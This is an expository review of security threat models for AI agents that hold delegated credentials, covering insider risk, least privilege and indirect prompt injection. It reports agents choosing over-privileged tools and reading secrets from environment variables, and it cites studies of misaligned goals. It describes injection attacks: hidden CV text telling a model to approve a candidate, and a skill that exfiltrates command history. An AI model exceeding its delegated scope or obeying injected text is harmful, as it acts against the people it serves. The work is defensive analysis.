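# Threat models for AI agents holding delegated privileges

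## Delegated privileges, threat models and the human insider

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. A chatbot only returns text, while an agent can also send an email, change a customer record, run a program or move money, and each of these actions requires permission on another computer system. People and organisations give the agent some of their own permissions, usually through a credential, which is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of who is making a request. Permissions passed on in this way are called delegated privileges. The agent's reach is everything its permissions allow it to read, change, send or delete.

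Employers have always given staff and contractors this kind of access, and they know from long experience that it can lead to harm. Security specialists call this insider risk. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argues that AI models with privileged access inside the US government pose an insider risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human personnel. The comparison is hard to dispute when it concerns access, since an agent with a clerk's login can reach whatever the clerk can reach. It is less convincing when it concerns behaviour, because an agent can go wrong in ways that a clerk rarely does, and employers designed their safeguards for clerks.

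### One refund, step by step

Suppose a support worker at an online shop has a customer's order open on her screen and types "refund this customer" into the company's agent. A typical system would handle the request in five steps and use a different credential at almost every step.

| Step | What happens | Credential in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The worker signs in to the support system and types her request. | Her own account, which allows refunds of up to $200. |
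| 2 | The agent's software sends the model her words, the order details and a description of the available tools. | The company's key for the model service, which pays for the model and opens no customer record. |
| 3 | The model returns a short text that names a tool ("issue refund"), an order number and an amount. | None. The text is only a proposal, and the model need not hold any token. |
| 4 | The agent's software runs the tool, which sends the request to the payments service. | The delegated credential: the worker's own token, a service account common to all workers, or a token for this one task. |
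| 5 | The payments service checks the delegated credential and records the refund in the database. | The payments service's own database account. |

Most of the risk depends on which credential the software attaches to the tool call. If it forwards the worker's token, the payments service will apply her $200 limit, but the agent can also do everything else her account allows. A shared service account needs a limit high enough for the most senior member of the team, so a junior worker may be able to use the agent to issue a $2,000 refund that she could not issue herself. A token for one task (one refund of at most $80 on one order, valid for ten minutes) avoids both problems. But some part of the system has to create that token, and it has to know the task before the agent begins.

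The choice also affects what an investigator can find out later. The database log shows the payments service's account and perhaps nothing about the worker. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for authorisation in agent systems, therefore gives each agent its own identity and forbids it to impersonate users. The system would check each action twice when the agent requests it, once against the agent's own identity and once against the authority delegated to it. In the example, the payments service would check whether this agent may issue refunds at all and whether this worker may refund this order.

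Larger systems have longer delegation chains. *Bounded Agents* (2026) treats as typical a company where a person starts a task, a coordinating agent divides it among sub-agents, and the sub-agents call tools over standard software interfaces. The question of the credential comes up again at every hand-over.

### Least privilege and ambient authority

Most of the vocabulary for these problems comes from the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s. Engineers still use definitions from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. A principal is the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and is therefore also the "unit of accountability". Propagation, now usually called delegation, occurs when a principal with access to something authorises another principal to access it.

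They also listed eight design principles, among them least privilege, the rule that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Their main reason was to limit the damage a program can do when it fails by accident. The rule also leaves fewer programs to examine when an investigator suspects misuse of a privilege. In one of their examples, an airline reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline may want to withhold the list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. An agent is over-privileged when it holds permissions beyond those its current task needs. The next section covers measurements of over-privilege in practice.

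Least privilege is hard to apply when a program picks up its permissions from its surroundings. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for authority that its user exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone entitled to enter. File permissions in Unix work like this. A program asks to open a file by name without presenting a particular credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under.

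Access control lists, the usual way to restrict access to resources, make it difficult to give a program fewer permissions than its user has. They record which principals may use each resource, and in practice those principals are user accounts. Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that treated each running program as a separate subject with its own permissions. An agent running in an employee's login session, like any other program there, may therefore open anything the employee may open, even if its task is only to refund one order or tidy a calendar.

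### Hardy's compiler

The standard example of what can follow is the loss of a billing file at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), about eleven years after it happened. Tymshare kept a compiler, the program that translates a user's code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output.

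Tymshare's engineers had also set up the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used, which it wrote to a file named STAT in the SYSX directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory. The company's billing information was in the same directory, in a file named BILL.

Then a user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked it to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the licence, and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

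Each component had worked as its designers intended. The user had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. According to Hardy, the fault arose because the compiler drew authority from both the person who invoked it and its own licence, and could not specify which it was using for each file. Miller and colleagues generalised this, defining a deputy as a program that has to manage authorities from several sources, and a confused deputy as one that someone has manipulated into using its authority inappropriately.

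Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found problems with each. The compiler could refuse any file outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse files in SYSX, but that directory did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access to it might want output there. Banning the name BILL would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and the programmers would have to extend the ban for each new one. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two, and some authorities had nothing to do with files. The rule for opening a file grew until Hardy needed fourteen logical operators to write it down.

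His preferred solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to a particular object. The compiler holds one capability for the statistics file, and the user gives it another for the output file. A user who may not write to BILL has no capability for BILL to give. Each capability both identifies a file and grants permission to use it, so the compiler cannot apply its own permissions to a file the user names.

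The refund agent has the same structure as Hardy's compiler whenever its software uses a shared service account. The order number and amount arrive as plain text, and the software adds the account's standing permission to issue refunds. An outsider who can influence the text can therefore use that permission. Capabilities would reduce this risk, but they don't prevent mistakes within the worker's own rights. If the worker may refund either of two orders and the agent picks the wrong one, every check will pass.

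*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) formally defines that remaining gap. Let P be the set of actions that the platform allows an agent to take, and D the set that its assignment covers. A delegated-scope violation is an action in P but outside D that changes the system's state. The paper considers several agents on shared infrastructure, each with a written record of the resources assigned to it and with technical permissions broader than that record. Nobody attacks the system, steals a credential or bypasses a control. Human organisations have the same gap between what staff can do and what they may do, and they close it "with process, not access control". An engineer who could restart another team's server leaves it alone because it belongs to the other team. Least privilege instead shrinks P towards D, so the paper exempts agents that run in a tight sandbox for each task.

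### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes how a system could come to harm. It states what the organisation wants to protect, who or what could harm it, how they could do it, and what safeguards are in place. A warning about agents is difficult to assess if any of these four parts is missing. For example, "the agent has access to email" leaves out what would cause the harm, and "the model makes mistakes" leaves out which asset is at risk.

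*Bounded Agents* offers a list of assets to protect that fits most companies: confidential data, tools and the operations they expose, cloud resources, outward channels such as email through which data could leave, financial and operational actions with irreversible effects, and the audit trail. The audit trail is easy to forget, but an agent that can alter its own log can remove the evidence an investigation would need. Saltzer and Schroeder's classification of harms still applies to all of these assets: someone reads information without authority, changes it, or prevents others from using it.

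A threat model limited to attackers omits some causes of harm. *Bounded Agents* assumes an adversary who can place content where the agent will read it, take full control of one participant in the chain (a sub-agent, a tool server or the coordinating agent), and learn the limits of the agent's permissions by observing which actions fail. It also considers a low-ranking user or sub-agent that tries to exceed its authorisation. *Permitted but Unauthorized* shows that a threat model need not include an adversary, because an agent can cause harm by acting outside its assignment even under benign conditions.

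An attacker may steal an agent's token and use it directly, or cause the same loss without compromising the agent. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes how an attacker can do the latter by manipulating the inputs that trigger an action, exploiting overly broad permissions, or getting a person to approve, without proper scrutiny, an action that the agent has presented as urgent. The system's permissions may allow the resulting action even though it violates what the organisation wanted. The paper also notes that an agent becomes a more valuable target as its authority grows, so extra permissions probably attract more attackers as well as increasing the possible damage.

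Barriers can act before, during or after the harm. Permission checks and rules that require two parties to agree act before it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this two-key arrangement because no single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to cause harm. During the harm, the organisation can withdraw the permission, but they pointed out that immediate withdrawal may severely disrupt legitimate work in progress, while a delay leaves sensitive information exposed. Afterwards, the organisation can rely on backups, reversals and insurance.

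A short threat model for the refund agent might therefore read as follows. The company wants to protect its money and its customers' records. A dishonest customer could cause harm by writing text that the agent reads, and the model could cause harm on its own by confusing two orders. In both cases, the harm would happen through the refund tool and its service account. The safeguards are a cap on each refund, a limit on the daily total, and a person who approves anything above the cap.

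### The human insider

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. CISA says in *Defining Insider Threats* that an insider can do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". It divides unintentional harm into negligence, where a person knows the rules and ignores them, and accident. Intentional harm comes from people who seek personal gain or act on a grievance. CISA adds two classes, one for insiders who work with an outside party and one for contractors or vendors with some access.

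Three kinds of insider are enough as a baseline for agents. The first is malicious. Pistillo and colleagues cite Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who shared counterintelligence with a foreign state, and Terry Childs, a network engineer who denied San Francisco administrative control over parts of its own network. The second causes harm by mistake, for example by mistyping an address and sending a confidential document to a competitor. The third is deceived or impersonated by someone else, as when an employee opens an attachment in a fraudulent email or a thief logs in with the employee's password.

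Official and commercial sources differ on whether compromised insiders form a separate category. CISA counts a click on a fraudulent email as an accident and has no separate class for stolen credentials. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust, quoted in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), divides incidents into malicious, negligent and compromised. The difference affects any comparison with agents, because an agent that follows an outsider's instructions resembles a deceived employee, whereas a thief who uses an agent's token does not need the agent.

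### What the 2026 Ponemon study measured

The most detailed recent figures on human insiders come from the Ponemon Institute, a research firm that has studied their cost since 2016. Its *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) draws on interviews with 8,750 information technology and security practitioners in 354 organisations and an analysis of 7,490 incidents. To be counted, an incident had to diminish a company's core data, networks or systems. Ponemon (2026), in *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks*, explains that the definition also includes outsiders who steal an employee's credentials, which the study calls "imposter risk". The interviews took two months and ended in September 2025, according to *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026), an announcement of the results by the study's sponsor, DTEX.

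| Type of insider | Share of incidents | Incidents per organisation per year | Average cost of one incident | Yearly cost per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent or mistaken | 53% | 13.8 | $747,107 | $10.3 million |
| Malicious | 27% | 6.3 | $742,125 | $4.7 million |
| Credential theft | 20% | 5.3 | $842,462 | $4.5 million |

Together the three types cost an average organisation $19.5 million a year. Carelessness accounts for about half of that because negligent incidents are frequent, and each costs nearly as much as a malicious one. Malicious incidents cost $4.7 million a year in total, as Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* correctly reports, although Ponemon's summary at one point gives that figure as the cost "per" incident.

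Organisations took 67 days on average to contain an incident, down from 81 in the previous study, and they contained only 13 percent of incidents in under 30 days. The yearly cost was $14.2 million where containment took less than 30 days and $21.9 million where it took more than 90. Ponemon concludes that faster containment lowers the cost, but some of the difference may arise because serious incidents take longer to contain. It is also unclear from the published summaries whether the 67 days run from the first harmful act or from its discovery, so the figure gives only a rough idea of how long a human insider can keep acting.

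All 354 organisations had suffered at least one material insider event. The study can therefore describe what incidents cost affected organisations but not how likely an ordinary company is to have one, and its averages are probably too high for companies in general. DTEX sells software for managing insider risk, and the study credits one class of such technology, user behaviour analysis, with average savings of $5.1 million. DTEX also gives a figure of 25.4 incidents per organisation, but 7,490 incidents across 354 organisations come to about 21 each.

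Cost estimates vary widely with the definition of an incident. Carrier Management (2026) cites the Ponemon total alongside IBM's 2025 data breach report, which puts the average cost of a malicious insider incident at $4.92 million, more than six times Ponemon's $742,125. IBM counts data breaches, while Ponemon counts a much wider range of events. Either figure can serve as a baseline for human insiders, as long as the same kind of event is counted for agents.

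The study's categories describe people, and it gives no corresponding loss figures for AI agents. Among the study's respondents, 44 percent expected malicious use of agents to increase the risk of data theft, but only 19 percent classified agents as equivalent to human insiders.

### What insider controls assume about people

Official guidance on insider threats still focuses on people. CISA revised its main guide to insider threats on 9 September 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the new material on AI concerns its use to manipulate or deceive. That material does not cover agents that hold access themselves. Pistillo and colleagues found the same gap in US government rules, most of which define an insider as a person or as personnel. The wording would be easy to change, but the controls also depend on assumptions about human nature that are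 harder to replace.

Insider threat programmes rely partly on insiders fearing punishment. The US National Insider Threat Task Force requires federal programmes to cover deterrence as well as detection and mitigation, according to its *Insider Threat Guide* (2024). Deterrence only works on someone who has a job, a reputation or their liberty to lose. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a "Top Secret" stamp cannot physically stop a document's contents from getting out, but serves as a notice that anyone who passes them on faces severe penalties.

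People also hesitate, and many ordinary safeguards implicitly rely on this. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, intended to create an opportunity for human judgement. A clerk who has to fill in a form before opening a celebrity's medical file has a moment to reconsider. An employee who receives a strange request from a supposed executive may feel uneasy and telephone a colleague.

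Training is the usual remedy for the careless majority. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a catalogue of security controls, includes employee awareness training among the duties of an insider threat programme, and Ponemon recommends regular practice in recognising fraudulent emails. Such training assumes that the trainee retains a lesson and applies it to new cases, which is disputed even for humans. Mika Aalto, co-founder of the security company Hoxhunt, told SecureWorld that punitive annual or quarterly training has failed to change behaviour.

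Insider programmes also depend on having time to intervene. CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation* advises that active management can "stop the trajectory" towards a harmful outcome. This assumes that a grievance builds up or a pattern of odd downloads emerges, and that managers, lawyers and security staff have days or weeks to confer. Containment times measured in months are consistent with this assumption. A person who copies files or alters accounts by hand also needs time to do extensive damage.

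Finally, responsibility is harder to assign for an agent's actions than for an employee's. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes monitoring of individual employees' activity on classified government computers. Such records are useful because each account belongs to one person, whom the organisation can question, dismiss or report to the police. In the refund example, a log entry under a shared service account can be traced to an agent, but responsibility for its action might lie with the worker who typed the request, the engineer who chose the credential, the company that trained the model, or an outsider whose text the agent had read.

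Pistillo and colleagues propose adapting the established measures, chiefly through adversarial testing of models in the setting where they will work, continuous monitoring, and controls that hold even if a model evades both. None of these relies on an agent's fear of punishment. Their memorandum is mainly about models that pursue goals their operators did not intend, and they concede that such behaviour in controlled tests does not establish that deployed models will do the same. Agents can also cause harm without such goals, because of three properties that bear directly on the assumptions behind insider controls. Text that an agent reads can redirect it, which is called prompt injection when someone places the text there to make the model follow their instructions. An agent can make a confident error, taking a wrong action without signalling doubt, checking or asking. It can also act faster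 than people can intervene, so much of the damage may occur within the time to stop, the interval between an agent's first harmful action and the moment it can no longer act.

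## How agents come to hold more privilege than their task needs

Each of these properties can cause damage only through actions the agent has permission to take. An agent without permission to delete a customer database cannot delete it, whether it is following an injected instruction or making a mistake. Permissions the task does not need therefore only increase the possible damage. Agents acquire them in several ordinary ways, most of which involve neither an attacker nor a deliberate decision to grant broad access.

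### Routes to over-privilege

The quickest way to connect an agent is to run it in its user's session, where it picks up the user's ambient authority. A browser agent, for example, can use every website where its user is signed in. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) point out in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that agents reach resources through access controls designed for people and services. An employee's account has to cover her whole job, while an agent using it may be doing a two-minute task. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that each action should be authorized when the agent calls a tool, because a broad credential issued at the start implicitly allows everything that follows.

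When several agents share a service account, the account needs the permissions of all of them. If three agents need four permissions each, with no overlap, the account must hold twelve, and each agent has eight it doesn't need. Sharing can also give the people who use an agent access they don't have themselves. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a company assistant that runs under enterprise-wide credentials. An employee without access to a code repository can ask the assistant to fetch the code, and so can anyone who takes over that employee's account.

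A token can be too broad even when only one agent uses it. Online services group permissions into bundles called scopes, and the smallest available scope may allow much more than the task requires. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools. An older type of GitHub token with the broad "repo" scope gives the agent roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, all of which work on every repository the user can access. Summarizing one repository's open issues requires only two tools that read from that repository. GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens that would allow only that access, but the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that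 may involve another repository. The broad token saves the user from creating a new token for each task.

A combination of permissions can give an agent powers that no single permission grants. To leak private files, for example, an agent must be able both to read them and to send data out. If it also reads text written by strangers, it may send private data to an outsider at a stranger's request. The developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Someone who reviews each tool separately will miss the risk. Withdrawing permission to read a file may not help, because contents the agent has already read stay in the model's context. Surapani and colleagues count limits on such combinations among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation. Goel adds the case of an agent in a closed test environment that can start a build pipeline, an automated sequence that tests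 and releases software. If the pipeline runs with production credentials, the agent indirectly gains powers that it lacks in the test environment.

Permissions also accumulate. An engineer adds one so that the agent can finish an urgent job, and nobody removes it because an unused permission causes no visible trouble. A related problem is that an agent's role can grow while its permissions stay the same. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other Five Eyes cyber security agencies, illustrates this with an invented procurement agent. To reduce friction, an organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually start to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk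 tool in its workflow and inherits its privileges, which are enough to modify contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action was taken under a trusted identity.

Finally, an agent may find a credential that nobody meant to give it. Developers often keep passwords and keys in configuration files or in environment variables, which are settings that any program in the same environment can read, and an agent that can run commands can read them too. Goel tested a small agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and it accessed secrets in environment variables in all ten runs without safeguards. The runs covered only one scenario, so they show that this can happen but not how common it is. A token that an agent found in its workspace also contributed to data loss at the software company PocketOS.

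Build pipelines had the same weakness before agents used them. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan et al., 2022) found that GitHub's pipeline system decrypted all the secrets a workflow mentioned and placed them in a folder that every step could read. Third-party components could therefore read secrets that the developer had passed only to another step.

### Granted, used and needed permissions

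It is easy to confuse granted, used and needed permissions when measuring over-privilege. Granted permissions are those the agent holds, used permissions are those it exercised during some period, and needed permissions are those without which it could not do its task. Over-privilege is the difference between granted and needed permissions. Most organisations can count only granted and used permissions, since usage logs don't show which permissions a task needs.

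Suppose two refund agents each hold 40 permissions. During a month, each uses 6. The task needs 4.

| Permissions | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Needed and used | 4 | 3 |
| Needed but not used | 0 | 1 |
| Used but not needed | 2 | 3 |
| Neither used nor needed | 34 | 33 |
| Total granted | 40 | 40 |

Each agent has 36 permissions that it doesn't need, but an administrator who compares the grants with the log will count 34 unused permissions and take that as the excess. If the administrator removes everything unused, agent A keeps two permissions that it doesn't need and has already shown a tendency to use. The result is worse for agent B, which keeps three unneeded permissions and loses one that the job requires, such as the right to reverse a mistaken refund, because no mistaken refund came up that month.

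Measuring whether an agent needs a permission requires testing what happens without it. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines such a test for single actions. An action is unnecessary if, when it is removed or neutralised and the task is run again, the rest of the procedure still works and the result still meets the user's goal. A sensitive action, such as sending data out or running a command, counts as over-privileged if it is unnecessary or if the user's request did not authorise it. Uploading a report, for example, is over-privileged when the user wants only a local summary, but not when the user asks for the upload.

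The number of permissions is a crude measure of excess privilege, since the right to read one calendar and the right to delete a database each count as one. An agent with two excess permissions may be more dangerous than one with thirty.

### Figures for the systems around agents

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege* begins its argument with three figures, two of which describe the computer systems in which agents work. The first comes from Microsoft's analysis of several cloud platforms, in which identities used only 1 percent of the permissions they had been granted. Microsoft published the figure on its security blog in March 2023, from its *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*. The figure covers cloud accounts in general. Because it compares used permissions with granted ones, it is little help in estimating how many of the unused 99 percent someone would need in an emergency, or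 how much of the used 1 percent was necessary.

Koishybayev and colleagues found that 99.8 percent of 447,238 GitHub workflows were over-privileged. A workflow is a file that tells GitHub's pipeline system which steps to run. They collected the workflows from 213,854 public repositories, which they identified from activity recorded between 2019 and July 2021. By default, GitHub gave every workflow write access to the whole repository, and a developer who wanted narrower access had to add a "permissions" field. Only 900 workflows had one, and only 62 percent of those set the permission to read-only.

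The figure therefore measures how rarely developers change a default. The study did not test what each workflow needed. It treated write access as excessive on principle, because a pipeline that tests and releases code should not normally change that code. Yet it selected repositories in which workflows had already acted on GitHub, for example by posting comments or updating files, and some of those workflows probably needed write access. GitLab, a competing service, did not give its pipelines write access to code by default, so GitHub's rate resulted partly from a design choice.

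Both figures are still relevant to AI agents because agents inherit accounts and pipelines that people had already set up. But neither figure shows what share of agents is over-privileged.

### Which tools agents choose

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and government. Each scenario gives the agent one task, three standard tools, and three tools that have broader powers or bypass safeguards. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. The standard tools make the change through the normal personnel system, which validates it and records it in an audit log. One of the more powerful tools writes directly to the employee database, and another uses master credentials to alter every company directory at once.

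All six tools can complete the task. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked this for every scenario, so an agent never needs a powerful tool. The standard tools return temporary errors unrelated to privilege, to imitate minor faults in real systems. The agent has up to five turns, and the benchmark records over-privileged use if the agent calls a powerful tool before trying every standard one.

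Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 percent of scenarios. Two small open models had the highest rates, Qwen3-8B at 64.9 percent and LLaMA-3.1-8B at 55.9 percent. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent, but even models with low rates did this more often after errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

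Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. Yang and colleagues trained two small models this way, and both became far less willing to carry out harmful tasks. But over-privileged use fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 percent in one model, and rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent in the other. A plausible explanation is that nothing in the scenarios looks harmful, since the user's request is legitimate and the agent has permission to use every tool.

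These results describe what agents do with permissions they already hold (the "used but not needed" row of the table). They don't show how many permissions companies grant. The tools were also simulated, and real deployments offer far more than six tools, often with overlapping functions.

Agents may choose over-privileged tools because nobody tells them which tools are powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), using the same 544 scenarios with eight models. They added a short note to each tool's description, giving its class (read, write or administer) and rating how much privilege it carries from 1 to 10. The note reduced the rate of over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, which halved the rate for the model that improved by that amount. A note in the same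 format about response times had no such effect, so the extra text alone cannot explain the improvement.

On most models, however, the note mainly delayed the use of powerful tools until every standard tool had failed once. The benchmark doesn't count powerful tool use after that point as unnecessary, even though each standard tool would have worked on a second attempt, so its published rates understate unnecessary use. The notes worked better when combined with an explicit instruction to prefer the least privilege. Agents then completed more scenarios without any powerful tool on seven of the eight models, and in the best configuration the share rose from 18.8 to 51.1 percent. Even in that configuration, agents either produced no result or used a powerful tool in almost half of the scenarios.

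### Over-privilege in published skills

Software written by someone else can also make an agent exceed its task. A skill is a package of instructions, often with programs attached, that a user installs to teach an agent a new procedure. Wu and colleagues describe a real skill named "deep-work", whose stated purpose is to record and chart periods of concentrated work. It also directs the agent to send the report to an outside recipient on the messaging service Telegram, and to collect network settings and the user's command history for transmission. A user who asks for a chart may never learn that the agent did anything else.

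Their tool, SkillScope, maps the actions in a skill's instructions and code, marks those that do not fit the skill's declared purpose, and generates user requests to test them. It then applies the removal test described above. Wu and colleagues collected 110,046 skills from public marketplaces and kept 68,312 after discarding duplicates and unavailable packages. SkillScope marked 8,328 of these as suspicious and confirmed over-privileged behaviour in 6,590, nearly 10 percent of the 68,312.

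The researchers tested SkillScope on 200 skills they had labelled by hand, half of them over-privileged. It achieved an F1 score of 94.53 percent, a measure that combines the share of problems a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. False alarms would make up a larger share of the flagged skills in the marketplaces, where harmless skills greatly outnumber over-privileged ones. If SkillScope wrongly flagged even 3 percent of harmless skills, nearly 2,000 of the 6,590 would be false alarms. The count also includes rarely installed skills alongside popular ones, and any skill that oversteps on even one of the generated requests. It therefore measures what publishers offer, and the share of agent sessions affected could be higher or lower.

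### Training an agent to use less authority

General safety training does not reliably teach agents restraint with permissions, so some researchers have tried to train for it directly. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 synthetic tasks. A separate program rated every action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: changing data, running code, reaching external systems, reading secrets, affecting a wide area, and leaving lasting changes. It rated each action before execution and again afterwards based on the observed effects, then kept the higher value.

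Each task has a limit, z_req, on every dimension. If the highest value the agent reached on a dimension is z, the excess is max(z − z_req, 0). A task that only requires reading a bug report has a limit of 0 for changing data, so an edit rated 0.6 produces an excess of 0.6. The same edit may produce no excess on a task that requires editing. Training rewarded the model for completing tasks and penalised the excess, including attempts that the system blocked.

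Tu and Tu then tested the model on 500 new tasks in 2,896 runs. It completed the task but exceeded its authority in 132 runs (4.56 percent) before training and 23 (0.79 percent) after. These figures leave out failed runs in which the model exceeded its authority, and the original model failed about 31 percent of its runs. Among completed runs, the rate fell from 6.6 to 0.8 percent.

The proportion of runs that were both successful and within limits rose from 64.36 to 98.48 percent. Most of that gain came from finishing more tasks, since the excess fell by less than four points. The result comes from the best of three training runs, which scored 97.63 percent on the same measure in a smaller set of test tasks, while the other two scored about 86. The tasks were synthetic and shared the design of the training environment, so it is uncertain how much of this restraint would carry over to a company's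 own systems. Tu and Tu recommend training in addition to permission checks and sandboxes.

### The official advice and the case for broad access

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners advise organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, because simplifying or abolishing the process may carry less risk. One design fault they warn against is checking permissions only when the agent starts, which allows an attacker to exploit an outdated approval. Taken literally, the advice on low-risk tasks would rule out the refund agent, which handles money and customer records.

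There is a serious argument for broad permissions, since an agent is useful largely because it can take steps that nobody listed in advance. If engineers could specify every step, an ordinary program with fixed permissions would often do the job more cheaply and predictably. An agent repairing a failed build may discover that the fault is in a second repository. If its permissions cover only the first, it must either give up or ask for more, and the user has to keep returning to work they wanted to delegate. Goel acknowledges that narrow tokens can complicate workflows and reduce an agent's autonomy.

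Frequent permission prompts may also weaken the protection they are meant to provide. Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93 percent of them. Prompts therefore seem rarely to change the outcome, though users may still be reading them and approving reasonable requests. Granting the right permissions at the start is also difficult. According to Tu and Tu, even leading models tested on the AuthBench benchmark made errors in both directions when asked to set permissions for a task, withholding access it required and granting access it did not.

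This argument supports giving an agent access to many things over the course of its work, which is different from giving it access to all of them at once. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* proposes to use that difference. The agent holds a small set of permissions at rest and borrows others for limited periods, within bounds that its owner has set. Borrowing draws on a budget at a rate given by

cost per minute = s × Σ(h × w),

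where the sum runs over the borrowed permissions. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination such as the lethal trifecta: it is 1.5 when one of the three elements is present and 3 when two are. The system refuses any request that would add the third, whatever the budget.

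In the paper's example, an agent that has read public comments is asked to repair a build in a public repository. Read access uses 1.5 units a minute, and read and write access together use 12. If the agent reads for six minutes, adds write access for another six, and then gives up both permissions, it uses 93 units. Holding both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would use 240. These numbers come from a simulation with illustrative parameters, and the design has not yet been shown to work in practice.

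A budget limits only how much access an agent has and for how long. An agent can disclose a secret within seconds, so the proposal would require separate approval for irreversible actions or forbid them. Its guarantees also depend on every permission being issued through its system. A key left in a configuration file or a token retained by a tool gives the agent access that the system cannot count or revoke.

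## How injected text borrows an agent's authority

An outsider can use an agent's permissions without holding its credential by placing text where the agent will read it, worded so that the model follows it as though the user had asked. This is called indirect prompt injection. In direct injection, the user types the malicious instructions. This usually matters less for delegated privileges, because the user often has the same permissions already.

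### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Before each step, an agent's software assembles one long text for the model. It contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, tool descriptions, and any emails, documents or tool results the agent has gathered. The model processes this as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the next token. It applies the same calculation to a sentence from the developer and a sentence from a stranger's email. Developers label the sections, but Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, point out that the labels are tokens too, so an attacker can imitate them.

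In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C compares prompt injection with an older problem, SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose a website builds a query by pasting a customer's name into a command. A customer who types SQL instead of a name may be able to make the database run it, and so read or change everything stored there. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the name separately. The database engine then treats whatever the customer types as a value.

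That fix works because a database engine handles commands and values differently. A language model has no separate input for values. In David C's example, a recruiter's system instructs a model to score a CV, and the CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The model receives both as text to continue. Developers can train a model to prioritize real instructions, mark which parts are data, or scan for attacks, but the model's design doesn't enforce the distinction. Blocking known phrases is especially weak because an attacker can reword the instruction.

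David C calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers could fix Hardy's compiler, a confused deputy, by giving it a separate capability for each file, but no equivalent fix exists for a model. Designers should assume that an attacker who controls the text can do whatever the agent's tools allow, and should limit those tools with ordinary software that does not depend on the model. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

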